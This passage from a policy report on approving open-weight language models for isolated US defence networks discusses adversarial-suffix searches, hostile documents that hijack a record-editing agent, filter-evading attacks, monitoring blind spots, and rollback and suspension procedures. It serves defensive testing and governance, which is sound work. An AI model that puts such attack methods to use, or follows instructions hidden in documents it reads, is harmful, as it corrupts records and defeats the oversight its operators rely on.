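A better test copies the attacker's method. The team runs a complete search on the public weights, then sends the best document through the real import process. Each search counts as one trial. If none of 30 independent searches succeeds, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that another search of the same size succeeds is about 10 per cent. One success in 30 raises the bound to 15 per cent.

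These bounds look much worse than 1 per cent, but they apply to a more realistic attacker. Improving them also takes a lot of computing time. Hofer and colleagues needed 2.4 hours for one automated rewriting search on a small model. At that rate, 30 searches would take three days on one processor, and a large model would need far more. The bound still doesn't cover an attacker who searches for ten times as long or uses an unpublished method. The approval should therefore state the length of the searches and the date, and the operator should expect the result to become less reliable as attack methods improve.

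### Should suffix resistance be a condition of approval?

There is a good case for refusing any model that is vulnerable to adversarial suffixes. An outsider can optimise a suffix unnoticed on the same weights that the enclave runs, and then needs to deliver only a short string. Tests by Tan and colleagues showed that local fine-tuning provides limited protection. An isolated site also cannot replace a weak model quickly, so the operator has the most freedom to choose a different one at admission. A firm requirement would give suppliers a reason to improve.

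The difficulty is defining what a model must resist. Requiring no successful attacks under unlimited search may exclude every model, as the results of the Gray Swan competition suggest. Requiring no successes also encourages weak testing, because a supplier or project team can meet the requirement by stopping the search after 50 steps instead of 500.

A requirement that applies only to suffixes would also favour models that ignore gibberish but can still be manipulated with ordinary language. The bare-model test usually measures whether a suffix can overcome refusals, so its result is of little use for judging the danger in an enclave whose operator has deliberately removed them.

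On balance, an operator should include suffixes among the attacks on the whole system, where the hijacking limit applies and the test counts altered records, rather than require the bare model to resist them before approval. A small model that screens documents for the main one is an exception. Its only job is to classify text correctly, including text written to deceive it, so the operator can reasonably limit the share of its decisions that a suffix can change after a search of stated length.

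The bare-model test is still useful for comparing versions. If a search of the same size succeeds on 20 per cent of requests to the current model and 60 per cent of requests to its proposed replacement, the update has probably weakened the model's defences. But with only 50 requests per model, a rise from 20 to 30 per cent could easily be chance. Even when success rates are similar, the number of steps before a success can reveal a difference. If the search succeeds on nearly every request to both models but takes 400 steps on one and 40 on the other, attacking the second takes about a tenth of the work.

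The operator can also use the result to decide how strong the other controls need to be. Suppose suffixes work on 40 per cent of requests to the bare model and a filter stops 95 per cent of those successful attacks. Then 2 per cent of requests get through. If the operator wants no more than 0.5 per cent, it needs another control that stops at least three-quarters of the rest. This assumes that the controls fail independently. An attacker who designs a suffix to get past the filter breaks that assumption, so the team also has to attack the model and its controls together.

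### The US authorisation to operate

US defence organisations may not run a software system without an authorisation to operate (ATO), in which a senior official formally accepts the risk of running it. The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) explains how this applies to AI. It covers AI systems in general, including chatbots and weapons, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

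Under the guide, the system that hosts a model needs an ATO, but the model itself does not. The model goes through a smaller procedure called Assess Only, and staff add the results to the host system's file. That evidence should include a list of software components and cover where the model came from, how its developer trained it, what the scans found, how it performed in security tests and how staff will control changes to it.

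If a scan finds a serious flaw, administrators repair the host system and test the model again in case the repair affected it. If they cannot repair the flaw before deployment, the authorising official can refuse permission or justify going ahead in a written plan that describes the remaining risk. A system with gaps in its evidence may receive only a limited, conditional authorisation.

Adding a model to an approved system will "typically not require a new system authorization", although the authorising official makes the final decision and should require one if the risk has changed. This default makes sense when one document classifier replaces another, but it would be a mistake when an agent that can edit records replaces a chatbot, even if both use the same weights.

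The guide gives much less help with deciding what result is good enough. It says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" and leaves the question to discussion between the technical team and the authorising official. The official therefore has to supply the attack budgets and limits in an acceptance table.

The guide also separates security from performance. Authorising officials are not responsible for how well a model performs, although they should consider performance figures in their decisions. An attacker could exploit this division by planting an omission that looks like poor performance, such as the missing shipyard in the earlier example. Each office might assume that the other is checking for it. The operator should name one person to investigate unexplained errors as possible attacks.

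*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the ATO process is slow and checks systems at only one point in time. It quotes a former intelligence officer who describes critical fixes "sitting on the shelf" while they waited for approval. Carroll searched public and internal government records for benchmarks and found none, so the average delay seems to be unknown.

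Carroll also objects that a second organisation needs its own ATO to use the same software, but this objection is weaker for language models. An ATO covers particular people, processes and technology working on one mission. Carroll would let a system that meets published critical controls spread across the armed services without repeating the authorisation, with exceptions such as nuclear command systems. That could save time on checks of the weights file, which is identical everywhere. But a hijacking rate depends on the tools, the documents and the wording of users' requests, so the second organisation still needs to measure its own.

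Carroll's main technical proposal is to replace much of the checklist with automated AI red teams that attack a system throughout its life. This would suit a threat that changes after approval, but inside an enclave, attacks written by the local model may be too weak to give a reliable result. Carroll also acknowledges that staff may trust automated results too readily and that a central store of every system's weaknesses would be a valuable target.

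The Pentagon is already moving towards faster approval. On 23 October 2026 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper to speed up accreditation of vendors' software. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Army plans to use frontier AI models for its security testing soon. The defence association AFCEA reports that the defence policy law for fiscal year 2026 also requires an expedited review process for products seeking an ATO.

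Having too few specialists makes it harder to admit models both quickly and safely. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Pentagon office responsible for overseeing AI had problems with staffing and coordination, while the department was reporting 378 uses of AI. The department's January 2026 strategy calls for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military work. An official who follows it may admit a model that rarely refuses requests, so access control and limits on the model's tools matter more.

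### Security controls for AI

NIST is writing a series of overlays to adapt its catalogue of safeguards to AI. Each overlay selects controls from the catalogue for a particular use and explains how to apply them, which should eventually give authorising officials more specific guidance. As of 20 October 2026, the project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which forecasts equipment failures or sorts job applications, for example. "Super Intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI in general.

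The project is behind schedule. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish the first two drafts by the end of June. It planned to follow them with separate volumes on generative AI and on agents, and to complete the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

Several of the controls in the outline would still be useful for language models, including checking the effects of a change before making it, verifying file integrity and provenance, and penetration testing. The outline assumes a system of "moderate impact", where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm. Many classified enclaves would need stricter controls, and NIST says it will reconsider the assumption. With only a list of controls, the operator must also decide how many attacks the penetration testers should try and how many may succeed.

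Congress has asked the Pentagon for more detailed rules. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) summarises a requirement for an AI security policy within 180 days (by mid-June 2026) and a report by the end of August. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* adds that the policy must cover data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access, and build on existing security frameworks. These are the right subjects, but a policy could cover jailbreaks without specifying how to test for them.

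Section 1513 of the same law calls for a physical and cyber security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys. Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* describes the framework as a first for the annual defence law. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) notes that the department must weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits. Weighing them could justify lighter tests for a model that only reads public documents and heavier ones for an agent that edits records.

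WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that the law also prohibits the acquisition of certain foreign AI technologies. An agency needs to check whether this rule covers a free download before it spends weeks on tests, because no test result can make a prohibited model lawful. The prohibition reduces dependence on suppliers that the government distrusts, but it provides no evidence about the permitted models, which still need the same tests.

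In *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, Ofonagoro (2026) stresses that running a model locally still requires testing, access controls and oversight.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Someone has to accept the risk that remains after the tests, and in US defence practice that decision belongs to the authorising official. The red team should not make it, because a team that also approves systems has a reason to play down the weaknesses it is supposed to describe accurately. Nor should the supplier, since it will not suffer the consequences of a false maintenance record.

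That official may understand network security well but know little about ship maintenance. The head of the maintenance office should therefore sign a statement of what errors the office can tolerate and how staff will keep working if the model is unavailable. If the search index contains documents from other agencies, their owners should also agree to the model's use, because a summary might reveal a source that the maintenance office doesn't know is sensitive.

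The official needs more detail than "Residual risk: medium" to make a choice. A more useful statement would be that none of 300 prepared documents hijacked the agent, one of 30 adaptive searches succeeded, the agent can alter records for one ship at a time, and staff can restore those records from a backup within a day. The official can then approve the agent, approve it without permission to edit, or ask for more tests.

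The approval should also have an expiry date. The weights will not change, but attackers will learn more about them.

### Changes that require new tests

An approval covers one configuration. Under AFACPO's *Cybersecurity Assessment and Authorization*, a draft US Air Force procedure, a new assessment starts when an authorisation expires or someone modifies a system in a way that affects its security risk. Such a modification is hard to recognise in a language model. A new sentence in the system prompt may look like routine editing, even though it can change every answer the model gives.

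An operator can avoid arguing about each case by agreeing in advance which tests follow which change.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New base weights | All of them |
| New quantization method or precision | File integrity, refusals, hijacking, backdoor scan and suffix search |
| New adapter or more fine-tuning | The same tests, plus extraction of planted secrets |
| New system prompt, filter or chat template | File integrity, refusals and hijacking |
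| New tool or wider permissions | Agent's account and hijacking |
| New source of documents | Access control and hijacking |
| New group of users | Access control |
| Update to the serving software | File integrity, known exploits, the fixed set of prompts and a small hijacking sample |
| Newly published attack | Hijacking with that attack |

Not every small change justifies 300 hijacking tests and 30 searches. A standard sample of 50 hostile documents would reveal a severe loss of resistance, but it would miss a moderate decline, because no successful hijackings in 50 tests gives an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the success rate. The operator should run the full test again after several minor updates, since small losses could add up without any one being noticeable.

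The team should replace the hostile documents from time to time. If developers keep adjusting filters until the same 50 documents fail, the test ends up measuring how well the filters recognise those documents.

Emergency security patches need to be installed before the full model tests are complete. If a flaw lets any user take over the server, waiting three weeks for those tests may be more dangerous than installing the fix first. The operator can install the patch after the integrity check and a short test, suspend the agent's editing permissions, and restore them when the longer tests are complete.

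### Monitoring without a vendor

The DoD guide requires monitoring after deployment, but an authorising official may accept the risk of skipping it if the reasons are in writing. An enclave should not use that exception for an agent that can change records, because no vendor is watching the system from outside. The guide also warns that attackers may flood a system with junk input so that monitoring takes more resources. Limiting how many imported documents the agent may process each day would reduce the resources needed.

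Staff need to know how much the monitoring misses. Suppose they would notice one hijack in four, and six months pass without a report. The same calculation as before gives an upper bound of 3 on the expected number of noticed hijacks, so the expected total could be as high as 12, or two a month. That is ten times the rate in the worked example. The harmless false edits that test the approval step can also show what share of hijacks staff notice later.

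NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends testing the monitors and protecting them from interference. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but its practices may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of a control incident covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed the agent to take. The definition therefore excludes cases where an agent follows an instruction that an attacker hid in a document. An operator that adopts these practices should extend them to such hijacking, because staff may not know at first whether an attacker caused the action.

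Congress may eventually give agencies a way to share such cases. A House Armed Services Committee proposal for the fiscal year 2027 defence law includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which would be especially useful to isolated sites. It also includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

### Rollback and withdrawal

Rollback means returning to the last approved configuration. Staff need a complete copy of it, including the adapter, tokenizer, system prompt, filters and serving software, because old weights may behave differently with new software. The DoD guide suggests containers, which package a program with the components it needs, as one way to make rollback easier. Staff should practise the procedure before they need it, and check that the old version does not bring back a security flaw that an update fixed.

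Restoring a model does not repair the records it changed. If an agent makes 200 edits a day and staff discover a hijack after 30 days, they have 6,000 edits to examine, which takes 100 hours at a minute each. The log should therefore link each edit to the request and documents behind it, so that staff can start with the edits that involved the hostile document.

The operator should decide in advance what will make it suspend the model. Strong reasons to do so are an unexplained change to an approved file, a restricted passage in the wrong user's prompt, and a confirmed hijack that altered a record. A duty officer should be able to suspend the model immediately, but only the authorising official should be able to restore it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations verify and strengthen containment before they let an agent resume work. For the maintenance agent, that would mean repeating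 the successful attack and trying new variations of it.

Carroll suggests rules that automatically remove systems whose owners do not fix known vulnerabilities. Such rules would give owners a strong incentive to fix them, but at a site that receives updates once a quarter, the deadline might pass before a fix can cross the air gap, leaving staff without a tool they rely on. Gradual withdrawal is usually safer. The operator first removes the agent's permission to edit, then its access to newly imported documents, and switches the model off if those limits are not enough. If an intruder may control the server, staff should disconnect it at once.

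Some models stay in use because nobody is responsible for removing them. In Federal News Network, Wilcom warns that "one-off experiments" can become long-term risks without a clear policy on acquiring, hosting, updating and retiring models. A trial model should have an owner and an end date, and lose network access on that date unless the owner asks for an extension.

When an agency permanently retires a model, the DoD guide requires staff to dispose of the weights, data, test results and containers securely. The agency's adapters may be secret even though the base weights are public, and the test results would show an attacker which methods worked. Staff also need to keep enough evidence to investigate a hijack they discover later. They can move the logs, the hashes of the retired files and one encrypted copy of the configuration to a separate archive, then erase the rest from the servers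 and backups.
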